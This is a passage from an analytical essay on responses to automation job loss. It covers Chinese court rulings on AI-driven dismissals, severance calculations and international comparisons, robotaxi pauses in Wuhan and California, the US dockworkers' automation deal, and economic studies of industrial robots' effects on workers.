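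Chinese labour disputes have to go through arbitration before a court will hear them. After Liu won in arbitration, the company sued, lost, appealed and lost again, according to both law firms. Some accounts describe only the arbitration, including Chen and Qin's Caixin report of April 2026, *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them*. This is probably because Beijing's labour bureau published the case on 26 December 2025 in a list of ten typical arbitration cases.

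Stephen G., in *China on AI Job Loss*, puts the award at 791,815 yuan ($113,956).

### The rulings in Hangzhou and Guangzhou

In Hangzhou, a supervisor named Zhou checked the output of AI language models for 25,000 yuan a month. His employer offered him a lower-level job at 15,000 yuan in early 2025, and dismissed him when he refused. He learned only during arbitration that the company considered his work redundant because AI could do it, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. Zhou won in arbitration, in the district court and in the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court, which published the case on 28 April 2026.

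The Hangzhou judges agreed with the Beijing arbitrators that AI was not an objective change. They also held that the company had not seriously negotiated, because the other job it offered came with an unreasonable pay cut of 40 percent. This second ruling may matter more to other employers. The Intermediate Court advised companies to retrain staff first and, if they have to move people, to make reasonable offers and cover extra commuting or housing costs. It did not specify how large a pay cut would be acceptable, so a company could try offering 20 percent less.

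In a Guangzhou case, a graphic designer named Wei had worked at a technology company for over three years when AI took over his work. Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) reports that the company had paid him 41,000 yuan in severance and that the courts made it pay another 35,000 ($5,200). The Guangzhou court published the case in June 2026, but it appears to be the one that *Chinese courts rule AI-driven layoffs and pay cuts illegal* (Wang, 2026) dates to 2024.

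The tribunals in these cases ruled on individual dismissals under Article 40. Larger layoffs fall under Article 41, which accepts major technological innovation as a possible ground. An employer that cannot dismiss one map collector because of AI may therefore be able to lay off 20, provided that it follows the procedure and still has too many staff after trying to change their contracts. News coverage tends to overstate the rulings. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), for example, reports that judges have refused to accept replacement by AI as a justification for mass layoffs.

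### What authority the cases carry

Chinese judges do not have to follow earlier judgments as English or American judges do. *2025 Year-End Supreme People's Court Typical Cases*, a post on the legal blog Supreme People's Court Monitor, describes how cases rank in authority. Guiding cases rank highest. The Supreme People's Court approves them, and they bind lower courts in practice. Reference cases come next, and a national database held 5,216 of them in December 2025. Typical cases, such as Liu's and Zhou's, usually carry less weight. Courts and agencies edit and publish them to guide lower courts, signal policy and educate the public.

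Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, told The New York Times, in a report reprinted by The Star, that there was now a "precedent-setting case". The case sets a precedent only in a loose sense, because a judge in another province could still decide differently. A Beijing lawyer cited by Stephen G. expects Liu's case to serve as a local reference and perhaps influence arbitrators elsewhere, especially in northern China.

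The rulings may send a stronger political signal than a legal one. The president of the Supreme People's Court, Zhang Jun, prefers typical cases for new problems because judges can publish them faster than formal interpretations of the law. Sheehan quotes a commentary from the state news agency Xinhua that repeats the arbitrators' reasoning and adds that companies enjoying the "dividends of AI" must protect their workers' employment. He guesses that the authorities see such rulings as a way to gain time by slowing the transition, not as a permanent solution.

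Officials choose which cases to publish, so three wins for workers do not show how often workers lose. Hangzhou alone handled 12,359 labour disputes in 2025, nearly 62 percent more than the year before. Sixth Tone reports that a growing number involved AI and big data but does not give a figure.

### What an unlawful dismissal costs

Chinese law requires severance of one month's pay for each year of service. A part-year of six months or more counts as a full year, and a shorter one counts as half a year. For high earners, the law caps both the monthly amount and the number of years. An employer that lawfully dismisses someone under Article 40 without notice must pay an extra month's wages. If the dismissal is unlawful, the worker can demand the job back or take double severance.

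A worker with ten years' service at 20,000 yuan a month, below the cap, therefore gets 220,000 yuan on lawful dismissal with pay in place of notice, and 400,000 on unlawful dismissal. The difference of 180,000 equals nine months' pay. More generally, for n years of service and a monthly wage w, the difference is

2nw − (n + 1)w = (n − 1)w.

After one year of service, the worker gets two months' pay either way, so the penalty gives almost no protection to young people and others who have just started a job.

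Liu had worked for 15 years and just under six months, which counts as 15.5 years. If his whole award was double severance, it equaled 31 months' pay at about 25,500 yuan a month. Zhou had joined the company in November 2022, according to ACS's *Tech worker replaced by AI wins court battle*, so double severance on a dismissal in the first half of 2025 would have been at most 150,000 yuan. He was awarded more than 260,000 yuan, which Sixth Tone reports also covered related losses.

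Whether such sums deter an employer depends on how much it saves by replacing the worker. If software costing 5,000 yuan a month replaces the worker who earned 20,000, the company saves 15,000 a month and recovers a payment of 220,000 in about 15 months, or one of 400,000 in about 27. The larger payment delays the return by a year, but a company that expects to use the software for five years would still go ahead. The rulings probably do more to raise negotiated settlements than to prevent dismissals, because a worker who knows that a court would award 400,000 has little reason to accept 220,000.

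Stephen G. reports that users of the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu expect most employees to avoid arbitration because it is tedious and could put off future employers. An employer can exploit this by paying nothing until someone complains. In the ten-year example, if every worker who complains wins, this costs less than paying everybody 220,000 as long as fewer than 55 percent complain. But a friend told Sheehan that workers often bring such cases and win, though Sheehan had initially guessed that labour law would not protect workers at scale.

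Enforcement is also a political problem. Eli Friedman, who studies labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the Chinese state "does not have the capacity or, frankly, the interest" to enforce its labour laws rigorously. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, whose work Stephen G. summarises, traces weak enforcement to local officials having to attract business while also applying labour laws that the central government issues to maintain stability. Growth and stability both support the party's claim to rule, so these officials have reason both to enforce the law and to overlook breaches.

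Workers in China who do collect severance can recover a large part of their loss. The clerk who earned 1,000 a month and lost 10,800 in missed and lower wages would get 11,000 if dismissed lawfully after ten years' service, and 20,000 if dismissed unlawfully. After one year's service, the clerk would get 2,000 in either case and still lose 8,800. Employers pay all of the severance, so the government can protect long-serving workers without spending public money or relaxing Xi's objection to welfarism.

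### Ways round the rulings

A company can legally avoid the penalty, most simply by not replacing people who leave. This takes longer than dismissal but requires no severance, and it is quick in jobs with high turnover, such as call centres. A company can also use short fixed-term contracts. When one expires, the employer can decline to renew it without a reason, though it owes ordinary severance. After two such contracts in a row, an employee can usually demand a permanent one, so the employer has to decide early.

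Under labour dispatch, the Chinese form of agency work, an agency employs the worker and the client company can send the worker back to the agency. Chinese rules limit dispatched workers to 10 percent of a company's staff, but companies can contract out a whole task and later cancel the contract. Employers can also end a worker's contract by mutual agreement under Article 36. They owe ordinary severance if they proposed the exit, and a worker who needs money quickly may accept less than a court would award.

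If companies respond to the rulings by hiring fewer permanent staff, the rulings will protect people like Liu partly at the expense of graduates.

### Dismissal tests in democracies

In the United States, Liu's employer would not have needed to give a reason for the dismissal, because employers outside Montana can generally dismiss people at will. The Law Reporters' *China's Courts Draw a Global Legal Red Line on AI Layoffs* notes that anti-discrimination laws and collective agreements set some limits, and suggests that American courts may eventually have to decide whether replacement by technology justifies a dismissal. Without new legislation, that question is unlikely to arise in ordinary cases, because the employer does not have to justify the dismissal.

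French law is almost the reverse of the Beijing guidance, because the Labour Code lists technological change as an economic ground for dismissal, even when the employer is not in financial difficulty. But the employer must first help the employee to adapt and look for another post within the company or group. In France, Liu's employer could have cited AI as grounds for dismissing him but still lost for not trying to keep him. French courts can also delay the introduction of AI. In February 2025, a court in Nanterre ordered a company to suspend new AI tools until it had finished consulting its works council.

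German judges generally accept an employer's decision to automate unless it is arbitrary. They check whether the employee's work has actually disappeared and whether the employee could fill a vacancy, if necessary after reasonable retraining. They also check whether the employer chose fairly among comparable staff by considering age, length of service, dependants and disability. These rules apply after six months' service in workplaces with more than ten employees.

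When judging layoffs, Japanese courts ask whether the company needed to cut staff, tried to avoid dismissals, chose people reasonably and consulted them properly. A profitable company that replaces staff only to save money could struggle to prove that the cuts were necessary. The best-known Japanese dispute over AI at work concerned pay, not dismissal. IBM Japan settled it in 2024 by agreeing to tell a union which factors its AI tool considered when assessing salaries.

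In 2019 a labour court in Las Palmas, Spain, came closer to the Chinese reasoning when it held that a company had unfairly dismissed an office worker whose tasks a software robot had taken over.

The table applies the general rules to a worker with ten years' service.

| Country | Is replacement by AI a valid reason? | If the dismissal is lawful | If it is unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | Not under Article 40 in the published cases; possibly in a larger layoff | 10 months' pay and a month's notice | 20 months' pay, or the job back |
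| United States | No reason needed | Nothing under federal law for a single dismissal | No general claim |
| France | Yes, if the employer has tried to redeploy the worker | At least 2.5 months' pay and usually two months' notice | Usually 3 to 10 months' pay on top |
| Germany | Yes, if the work has gone and no suitable post is free | Four months' notice, often no severance | The job continues, though many workers settle for money |
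| Japan | Only if the cut is necessary and the employer has tried to avoid it | 30 days' notice, no severance by law | The job continues, with back pay |

In the same NPR report, Guang Li, a specialist in Chinese employment law at Taylor Wessing, said China's law was "to some extent" more protective than that of Germany, Europe or the United States. The table supports this for payouts after long service. But a German or Japanese worker who wins a dismissal case after only one year on the job has a stronger bargaining position than a Chinese worker, because the employer has to keep paying wages or buy the worker out. Double severance in China would come to two months' pay.

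## Case studies of robotaxis, ports and factories

Taxi drivers who lose passengers to robotaxis, or self-driving taxis, have no contract with the companies that run them. The rulings for Liu and Zhou don't protect these drivers, because no employer has dismissed them to replace them with a machine. To get protection, they have to persuade officials to limit robotaxis. Dockworkers and car workers can bargain with the employer that wants to automate, and some have tried to stop machines before they were introduced.

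### Taxi drivers in Wuhan

Baidu, the search engine company, runs China's largest robotaxi service, Apollo Go. It tested the service mainly in Wuhan, a city of 14 million people, partly because officials there regulated driverless cars more lightly than officials elsewhere did, according to Fortune's *China’s gig workers stress over their incomes* (2024). By the summer of 2024 Baidu had more than 500 robotaxis in the city and planned to add 1,000 by the end of the year.

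The best-documented objection came from Wuhan Jianshe, a taxi company. On 20 June 2024 it wrote to the local authorities that four of its drivers had stopped working since April and that more faced large pay cuts, according to TechNode's *Baidu shares surge on growth prospects of robotaxi business* (2024). The company wanted tighter limits on where robotaxis could operate. Sheehan points out that more of the letter is about ride-hailing apps, which had been hurting taxi firms for years. The company also had its own margins to protect, so the letter does not reliably show what drivers wanted.

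Robotaxis still made up only about 1 percent of the market, according to *Can Driverless Taxis Ensure Safety and Punctuality?* (Zhai, 2025). The city had 29,400 ride-hailing cars working on an average day, so even 1,500 robotaxis would have been only about one for every 20 of those cars. But robotaxi rides were very cheap because Baidu subsidized them. Bloomberg's reporters paid about 14 yuan for a ride of nearly 10 km after a discount of almost 26 yuan, which was close to two thirds of the fare. The subsidy therefore caused some of the drivers' loss of income, and Baidu had not yet shown that its cars could carry passengers more cheaply than human drivers could.

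Many drivers had few other job options. Inquirer's *China’s drivers fret as robotaxis pick up pace — and passengers* describes Liu Yi, a 36-year-old in Wuhan who began driving part-time when construction work slowed, joining about 7 million ride-hailing drivers nationwide. A government that automates driving during a property slump removes work that people rely on after losing other jobs. If performance legitimacy protects workers mainly when other work is scarce, it should have protected these drivers.

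The letter spread online, and the argument grew in July after a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not seriously hurt. Complaints that robotaxis were "stealing people's rice bowls" became a top trending topic. Wuhan's government did not answer Bloomberg's repeated questions about jobs, and Beijing had taken no public position by 18 July, according to MLex's *China's robotaxi ambitions prompt soul searching on job losses in Wuhan* (2024).

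Regulators then reportedly stopped approving new robotaxis, though accounts differ on when and for whom. The Star's *China suspends autonomous driving permits after Baidu outage* (2026), a Bloomberg report, dates the freeze to late 2024 and says it lasted several months and was meant to calm public sentiment. Scanlon places it in the second half of 2024 and says it stopped Baidu from adding vehicles and expanding into more cities. Zhai describes a "policy cooling-off period" of nearly six months for the whole industry.

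If there was a national freeze, it was not complete at first. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Timeline of city's development of robotaxi industry* (2025) records that four companies received the city's first licences for driverless demonstration rides in July 2024. At the end of that month Hengqin, an island in the south, opened all its public roads to autonomous test vehicles. The evidence is good enough to conclude that approvals slowed after the outcry and that several observers thought jobs were the reason. It does not include a published order, so nobody outside the government can check the terms of any freeze.

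The pause ended with laws to promote the industry. On 30 December 2024 Wuhan announced that its regulation on developing intelligent connected vehicles had won provincial approval, and Beijing passed its own the next day. Both took effect in spring 2025. The pause gave Wuhan's drivers about half a year without new competitors, but existing robotaxis could keep working, and there are no reports of payments to drivers. In terms of the earlier models, officials slowed down when the political risk rose and sped up again when it fell.

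### A rumoured strike and a claim about delivery vehicles

Sheehan also heard that taxi drivers in Wuhan had organised a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until the system stopped working. He searched for a record of this and found none. Censors may have removed the evidence, or somebody may have misremembered. An organised action by workers would explain why such a brief online row made so strong an impression on the policy advisers Sheehan interviewed. If there was no such action, the case suggests that anger on social media alone can make that impression.

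A second report concerns Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, which uses autonomous delivery vehicles but relies on millions of human couriers. An industry representative told Scanlon in Beijing in November 2025 that the government had pressed Meituan to limit the number of these vehicles in order to protect the couriers. The claim rests on this one unnamed person, who may have known of the pressure directly, but it is also easier for an industry to blame the government than to admit that its vehicles are too expensive or not yet good enough. If the account is right, Chinese officials can slow automation by privately pressing a large company, and researchers who count only published rules will miss it.

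### The mass stoppage of March 2026

On the evening of 31 March 2026, Baidu robotaxis stopped in the middle of Wuhan's main roads. According to *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (数智研究社, 2026), 80 to 100 cars stopped, and other vehicles hit some of them from behind. One passenger was stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours, and the emergency button brought no effective help. Police reported no injuries and blamed a system fault. Baidu suspended its service across the city the next day.

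This time the authorities acted within weeks. Three agencies, including the industry ministry, met officials from cities with robotaxis and told local governments to review their safety arrangements. According to the same Bloomberg report, also carried by The Edge Singapore, regulators stopped issuing new licences nationwide for cars that need no human driver. Companies could not enlarge their fleets, start new tests or enter new cities. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and The Standard's *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports* notes that Reuters could not immediately verify the story.

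Robotaxis already on the road elsewhere kept running. Baidu's rival Pony AI reported normal service in four large cities. On 25 May, during the reported halt, Shenzhen revised its law to admit highly automated vehicles more widely. The aim was city-wide driverless taxi service (Trivium China, *Shenzhen clears the way for city-wide driverless taxis*, 2026). The city government was preparing for faster growth while national regulators held back new licences.

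Regulators finished their review in late June and gradually resumed issuing permits in some cities, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026), another Bloomberg report with unnamed sources. One of the first permits went to the company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, residents saw Baidu's cars on the streets from early July, some with safety drivers. By 3 August, passengers could order a car in three districts, according to ifeng.com's *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (2026). The service avoided the busy centre at first, and in one district users waited a long time without getting a car.

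Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation. By early September, Baidu had still not disclosed what went wrong or how it had fixed it, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Residents therefore had to accept that the cars were safe without seeing the evidence.

The motive for this halt was mainly safety. A technical failure triggered it, a safety review ended it, and the national standards that followed concern how vehicles behave. Hu's *Robotaxis are autonomous taxis* explains that an accident in Zhuzhou, where another operator's robotaxi injured people, added to the pressure. Bloomberg reports that Beijing was also weighing public anger about AI and jobs. That may have made officials more willing to stop the industry, but none of the reported conditions for restarting concerned drivers' incomes. Counting both Wuhan pauses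 as worker protection would therefore overstate the evidence for it.

Baidu's robotaxi service grew despite both pauses. 杨 (2026) reports in *百度Q3财报* that Apollo Go was present in 30 cities worldwide by October 2026 and drove about 34 million km in the third quarter. Driverless orders in Shenzhen rose by about 170 percent from the previous quarter. Assuming each car covers 250 km a day, that distance would take roughly 1,500 cars. Baidu had hoped to have that many in Wuhan alone by the end of 2024. The pauses may explain part of the shortfall, as may the business's losses, which JPMorgan analysts described in 2024 as "discouragingly deep".

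### Robotaxis in California and New York

California's drivers had more ways to object than Wuhan's, but the state did not pause robotaxis to protect their jobs. In August 2023 its Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let the robotaxi companies Cruise and Waymo charge for rides around the clock throughout San Francisco. City officials, taxi drivers and the Teamsters, a large transport union, had opposed the expansion. They could speak at public hearings, but the governor appoints the commissioners and the city had no veto.

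The Teamsters also asked the legislature to require a trained human in heavy self-driving trucks. Legislators passed such a bill by large majorities in 2023 and another in 2024, but Governor Newsom vetoed both. In 2025 he signed a law that lets ride-hailing drivers form unions and bargain collectively, which may give them a share of what Uber and Lyft earn but no control over Waymo.

Safety regulators have been much quicker to restrict robotaxis. In October 2023 a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had already hit, and California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits about three weeks later. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding the business in December 2024. In November 2026 the same department barred Waymo from the state's freeways after the company's cars drove into work zones. The department found "an imminent hazard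 to public safety" (Popa, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, 2026). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every American market (CNA, *Waymo pauses robotaxi rides on US freeways after California ban*, 2026), although its cars could still use other roads.

In December 2025, a blackout in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights and Waymo cars stopped where they were, as Baidu's did in Wuhan three months later. Waymo resumed service about a day after suspending it, while Baidu took four months to return to part of Wuhan. The comparison is rough because the San Francisco stoppage began with the power supply and the Wuhan one apparently began inside Baidu's own system, which gave regulators more reason to be strict in Wuhan. Still, it contradicts the idea that China always puts deployment first. According to Gioino (2026), in *“萝卜快跑”大规模故障后，自动驾驶牌照被曝暂停发放*, the United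 States had introduced no new federal measures by May 2026 despite a series of robotaxi incidents.

Drivers did better in New York, where the law did not yet allow driverless taxis. In January 2026 Governor Hochul proposed to permit a limited commercial service outside New York City. Taxi and transport unions campaigned against the proposal, and in February Hochul withdrew it because it lacked support in the legislature. She was running for re-election that year, which may have mattered, but so did the existing law. Opponents in New York only had to keep it in place, while those in California had to pass a new law over a governor's objection.

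### The dockworkers' contract

Unlike drivers in Wuhan and California, dockworkers on the American East and Gulf Coasts can close the ports. In June 2024 their union, the International Longshoremen's Association (ILA), broke off contract talks after learning that a terminal in Mobile, Alabama, used an automated gate to process trucks without union members. About 45,000 dockworkers went on strike on 1 October. President Biden declined to use a federal law that would have let him seek a court order sending them back to work for 80 days.

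The strike ended after three days with an agreement on pay, and the two sides postponed negotiations on automation. In December the president-elect, Donald Trump, publicly sided with the union, writing that the money saved by automation was nowhere near the harm it did to workers. The union and the employers' alliance reached a deal in January 2025. Union members approved it the following month with almost 99 percent of the vote, and it runs until 30 September 2030.

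The contract keeps an existing ban on fully automated terminals and on equipment that works without human involvement. Employers may introduce semi-automated equipment if they agree with the union on how to protect jobs. According to press accounts, they must also hire a dockworker for each semi-automated crane they add. If one person at a screen could supervise four such cranes, a terminal would still have to employ four people. It would save nothing on crane operators, so it would buy the cranes only if they were faster, safer or took up less space.

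The new deal also raises dockworkers' basic pay from $39 to $63 an hour over six years, an increase of about 62 percent. Since the 1960s employers have paid a royalty on containerised cargo to compensate dockworkers for work lost to containers, and the deal gives the full fund to the union's members. Unlike the typesetters in Krusell and Ríos-Rull's example, the ILA has won a share of the gains as well as a delay. Shipping lines and terminal operators pay first and presumably pass much of the cost on to importers and their customers.

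Elections alone cannot explain this result, because a different dockworkers' union on the West Coast, under the same president and Congress, accepted automation in a 2008 contract. Several terminals in Los Angeles and Long Beach have since installed automated equipment. The ILA's ban came from an agreement between private parties rather than a law, while two presidents from opposing parties refused to weaken the union, one of them a month before an election.

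### Hyundai's humanoid robots

In January 2026 Hyundai Motor Group presented a production version of Atlas, a humanoid robot built by its American subsidiary Boston Dynamics. The group plans to use Atlas at its new plant in Georgia from 2028, first to put parts in order for the assembly line and then, from about 2030, to do assembly work. It also wants to be able to build 30,000 robots a year.

Hyundai's union in South Korea objected within weeks, though the robots were two years away and meant for another country. The union warned in its newsletter that not one robot would enter a workplace without an agreement between labour and management. It calculated that staffing one position around the clock takes three workers who together earn about 300 million won a year, while a robot costs little beyond maintenance once bought. It also feared that Hyundai would move production to the automated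 American plant. The union's veto in South Korea would then have little effect, because it has no members in Georgia.

President Lee Jae-myung, whose party is generally friendly to unions, did not support them on this. A week later he compared the technology to a huge cart that nobody could avoid and urged people to adapt. Lee was elected, but unionised car workers are a small, well-paid part of the electorate, and the president of an export-dependent country also has to consider whether its largest carmaker can compete. The government left the matter to the two sides, though the union has had a stronger bargaining position since the right to strike widened in March 2026.

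The union's threat will be tested only when Hyundai tries to bring Atlas into a Korean plant. The dispute is good evidence of how early an organised workforce will object to a machine, but we can infer little from it about how long the workforce can delay one.

### The cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Who decided | Delay | Compensation for workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wuhan robotaxis, 2024 | Taxi company's letter and online anger about jobs | Regulators, without a published order | Up to about six months for new approvals | None reported |
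| Wuhan robotaxis, 2026 | About 100 cars stopped in traffic | National regulators and local authorities | About three months for new licences, four for service in Wuhan | None reported |
| Meituan's delivery vehicles | Concern for couriers, according to one unnamed source | Government, level unknown | Unknown | None reported |
| San Francisco robotaxis, 2023 | City officials and drivers opposed expansion | State commission | None on the grounds of jobs | None |
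| Waymo on California freeways, 2026 | Cars entered work zones | State motor vehicle department | Freeways closed to Waymo since November | None; the case did not concern jobs |
| New York robotaxis, 2026 | Governor's proposal to legalise a limited service | Governor, for lack of votes in the legislature | Proposal withdrawn | None |
| East and Gulf Coast ports | Automated gate, then a strike | Union and employers | Full automation barred until September 2030 | Higher pay, container royalties and guaranteed hiring |
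| Hyundai's humanoid robots | Company's plan for its Georgia plant | Union and company | None yet; first use planned for 2028 | None agreed |

The longest guaranteed delay and the only substantial compensation went to workers who could strike and whose strike would hurt many others. Independent unions that could call such a strike are illegal in China, so electoral democracy may help workers indirectly by allowing them. But voting by itself did little for San Francisco's taxi drivers. Wuhan's drivers, who had neither a vote nor an independent union, seem to have won a longer robotaxi pause over job concerns than San Francisco's drivers did.

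Eight cases cannot establish how often either kind of government gives way. People wrote about these disputes because somebody objected loudly or a machine failed in public. When a warehouse installs robots and nobody protests, there is no dispute to study, and China's controls on speech and organisation probably hide more of its disputes. To estimate how often officials delay automation, a researcher would need a list of all comparable projects, including those that went ahead without trouble. Approval records for robotaxis in every Chinese and American city would be a start, but in China the decision to stop approving them appeared in no public record.

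The cases also differ in too many ways at once. A port has a few employers and one gate that pickets can block, while a city's taxi drivers compete with each other for passengers. Robotaxis are the fairest comparison here because Waymo and Baidu offer similar services, but Baidu was losing money on discounted rides and might have slowed its expansion even without a freeze. The delays also don't show what happened to the workers. A half-year pause could have let a Wuhan driver find a better job or just put off the same loss until spring, and drivers' earnings weren't tracked long enough in any of these cases to tell which happened.

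## Studies of what industrial robots did to workers

Records on factory workers are much better than those on Wuhan's taxi drivers. Firms have been installing industrial robots for decades, and economists have compared their spread with household surveys in China, local employment data in the United States and social security records in Germany. Robots seem to have reduced factory employment in all three countries, but the results differ on whether new jobs elsewhere made up for the loss and on which workers bore it.

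### How researchers measure exposure

The International Federation of Robotics, the industry's association, publishes robot numbers by country and industry but not by city. Researchers therefore estimate each city's robot exposure from its mix of industries:

exposure = the sum, over all industries, of (industry's share of local jobs) × (robots added nationally per 1,000 workers in that industry).

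Suppose a country has only car and clothing factories. Over ten years, car makers add 30 robots per 1,000 workers and clothing makers add 1. In a city where 20 percent of jobs are in cars and 80 percent are in clothing, exposure to robots is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 1 = 6.8 robots per 1,000 workers. In a city with 5 percent of its jobs in cars and the rest in clothing, it is 0.05 × 30 + 0.95 × 1 = 2.45. Researchers then check whether jobs and wages did worse in the first city. They use job shares from before the robots arrived, because robots may change the shares. Exposure only predicts how many robots a city added, so a city whose car plant never bought a robot still scores 6.8.

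A boom in car sales could distort this comparison. Car makers would buy robots and hire people at the same time, and robots would look harmless even if they replaced workers. To deal with this, researchers use robot adoption by the same industries in other countries as an instrument, a substitute measure that local conditions should not affect. If car makers in Spain, Italy and Sweden also add many robots, the likely reason is that robots have become better at building cars.

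The method works only if robot adoption abroad is related to how local workers fare solely because it predicts adoption in China. A worldwide boom in demand for phones would violate this assumption, because it would raise both robot purchases in Europe and hiring in China. The assumption would also fail if European factories used robots to take orders away from Chinese competitors, because researchers would then wrongly attribute the lost Chinese jobs to robots in China.

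### Chinese cities and their workers

*Is an Army of Robots Marching on Chinese Jobs?* (Giuntella and Wang, 2019) compares 261 Chinese prefecture-level cities between 2000 and 2016, using robot adoption in nine European countries as the instrument for the cities' exposure to robots. An increase in exposure of one standard deviation had no clear effect on the share of the population with a job. In the state-owned sector, however, that share fell by about a third of a standard deviation, and annual wages fell by 7.7 percent.

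The losses in the state sector are hard to reconcile with selectorate theory, at least if state employees count as insiders whom the government wants to protect. Giuntella and Wang suggest that the losses occurred because innovation subsidies go preferentially to state-owned and politically connected firms. But the employment estimate is only weakly significant, and the government was restructuring state industry for other reasons early in the period. The city statistics also count only people with local household registration as population, so they miss many of the migrants who work in factories in places like Dongguan.

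Studies that follow the same people over time provide better evidence. *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2024) uses a national survey of 7,098 wage workers outside farming, with interviews in 2010 and follow-ups every two years until 2016. When exposure to robots in a worker's city rose by one standard deviation, the worker's chance of having a job fell by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 percent. Most of those who lost work were looking for another job.

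People who kept working earned 7.8 percent less per hour and worked about 8 percent longer, so their annual earnings hardly changed. They already averaged 220 hours a month, so the increase was roughly 18 hours. These figures are less reliable than the ones on employment because they cover only 2010 to 2014, rely on self-reports and use an instrument that predicts exposure much less well in the smaller sample. In an earlier version of the research, the estimated increase in hours was 14 percent.

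The effect of one standard deviation more exposure differed by age, here in percentage points:

| Age | Share with a job | Share taking technical training | Share retiring early |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16–24 | −3.7 | +4.2 | No effect |
| 25–44 | −4.1 | +1.4 | No effect |
| 45–59 | −6.9 | No effect | +0.4 |

Older workers lost the most jobs and took no extra training. Among the youngest, the increase more than doubled the share in training, which had averaged about 3 percent. China's current policy documents rely heavily on retraining. If the pattern holds for AI, retraining will miss the workers who need help most unless officials make a particular effort to include them.

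Schooling mattered even more than age. Employment fell by 7.2 points among people who had not gone beyond middle school and by much less among those who had finished high school. Giuntella and colleagues found no significant effect on people with at least three years of college. Men lost more jobs and more hourly pay than women, while women's hours rose more.

The evidence on migrants is mixed. The 2019 study found that provinces with higher exposure had a smaller share of migrants in their population, but the later study found that exposure did not make workers more likely to move. Both could be right, because migrants already in factory cities may have stayed while people who would otherwise have left their villages did not go. A survey of urban workers would not include the second group. The later study's finding also casts some doubt on the belief of Guangdong's officials that displaced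 migrants would simply return home.

Families absorbed part of the loss by borrowing. *How do Workers and Households Adjust to Robots?* (Giuntella, Lu and Wang, 2022) found that one standard deviation more exposure to robots raised household borrowing by about 10 percent and had no detectable effect on consumption or savings. Families also had slightly fewer children and spent 24 percent more on after-school classes and activities, presumably to keep their children out of jobs that robots could do.

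Beraja and Zorzi's case for slowing automation depends on displaced workers being unable to borrow through the hard first years. Chinese families seem to have been able to borrow, which weakens the case for slowing automation in China. However, the estimate is an average over all households in exposed cities, and most of those households did not lose a job. A family whose only earner was dismissed may have cut its spending sharply without changing the average much. Families that borrowed also have to repay the debt, so they may have had to cut spending after the survey ended.

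### Why firms with robots often hire more people

Studies of individual companies give a more positive picture of China. *The cause and consequence of robot adoption in China* (Freeman, Liu and colleagues, 2025) examined companies that imported robots between 2001 and 2012, when most of the country's robots came from abroad. Companies that used robots became more productive, employed more people, paid higher average wages and gained market share. Yet an earlier version, *Minimum Wages and the Rise of Firms' Robot Adoption in China*, estimated that one robot replaces about 15 workers.

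A company can replace workers with robots and still add jobs if it takes sales from competitors. For example, two firms in the same city might each have 1,000 workers who make 1,000 machines a year. One installs robots that replace 150 workers at the old level of output. Its costs fall, it sells 1,300 machines, and it now needs 850 × 1.3 = 1,105 workers. Its rival sells only 700 machines and employs 700 people. A researcher comparing the two firms would see employment grow by about 10 percent at the firm with robots and fall by 30 percent at its rival. A researcher comparing their city with another would see a loss of 195 jobs out of 2,000.

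Successful firms are also more likely to buy robots. In *Robot Imports and Firm-Level Outcomes*, Bonfiglioli, Crinò and colleagues (2023) used French data from 1994 to 2013 to separate the effect of automation on jobs from the effect of demand. Rising demand led firms to both import robots and hire, so robot imports and employment were positively correlated. When automation increased for reasons unrelated to a firm's own demand, it led to job losses.

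Regional studies include rival firms only if they are in the same region. They also compare places more exposed to robots with places less exposed, so they miss benefits that reach the whole country, such as cheaper cars. Neither regional nor firm-level studies measure the total national effect.

Even so, competition between firms cannot account for all the positive results from China. In *Can Robotization Save Jobs from Slowbalization?*, Ma, Yu and Zhang (2025) compared prefectures during the export slowdown of 2010 to 2016. They used customs records of robot imports, which show where the machines went more directly than predictions from industry shares. For an average export shock, employment held up about 0.16 percentage points better in a prefecture at the 75th percentile for robots than in one at the 25th. Firms in the prefectures with more robots sold more within China and hired more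 managers, especially managers with college degrees.

This finding covers the same years as the household survey but does not contradict it. Robots could replace some of a city's workers while making its factories more competitive, so that the city lost fewer jobs to the slump. Ma and colleagues therefore give a reason why a growth-based government might promote robots even in bad times. The same workers did not necessarily benefit, because an assembler who left school at 15 is unlikely to qualify for a new graduate management job.

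Chinese robot use has also grown far beyond what any of these studies cover. Firms installed 96,500 robots in 2016, and *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a paper on testing robots, reports that they installed 354,000 in 2025. The effects per robot could now be smaller, if firms automated the easiest jobs first, or larger, since newer robots can do more.

### The United States and Germany

American workers did worse than German ones. In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020) compared commuting zones, areas within which people live and work, between 1990 and 2007. One more robot per thousand workers lowered the share of the population with a job by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42 percent. The employment estimate is near the bottom of the range in their 2017 working paper, 0.18 to 0.34 points.

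A fall of 0.2 percentage points means two fewer jobs per 1,000 residents. If about 600 of those residents work, one robot per 1,000 workers is 0.6 robots per 1,000 residents. Each robot therefore reduced employment by about 2 / 0.6 = 3.3 jobs.

The American losses were largest in manufacturing and among people without a college degree, and they were larger for men than for women. Newer robots threaten much the same groups. In a 2026 index that rates occupations by how far robots could do their tasks, exposure is highest in low-paid jobs that require little schooling or creativity. Di Giacomo and Lerch, cited in *Robots and the Public Finance of Disability Insurance* (2026), found that some displaced Americans ended up on disability benefits.

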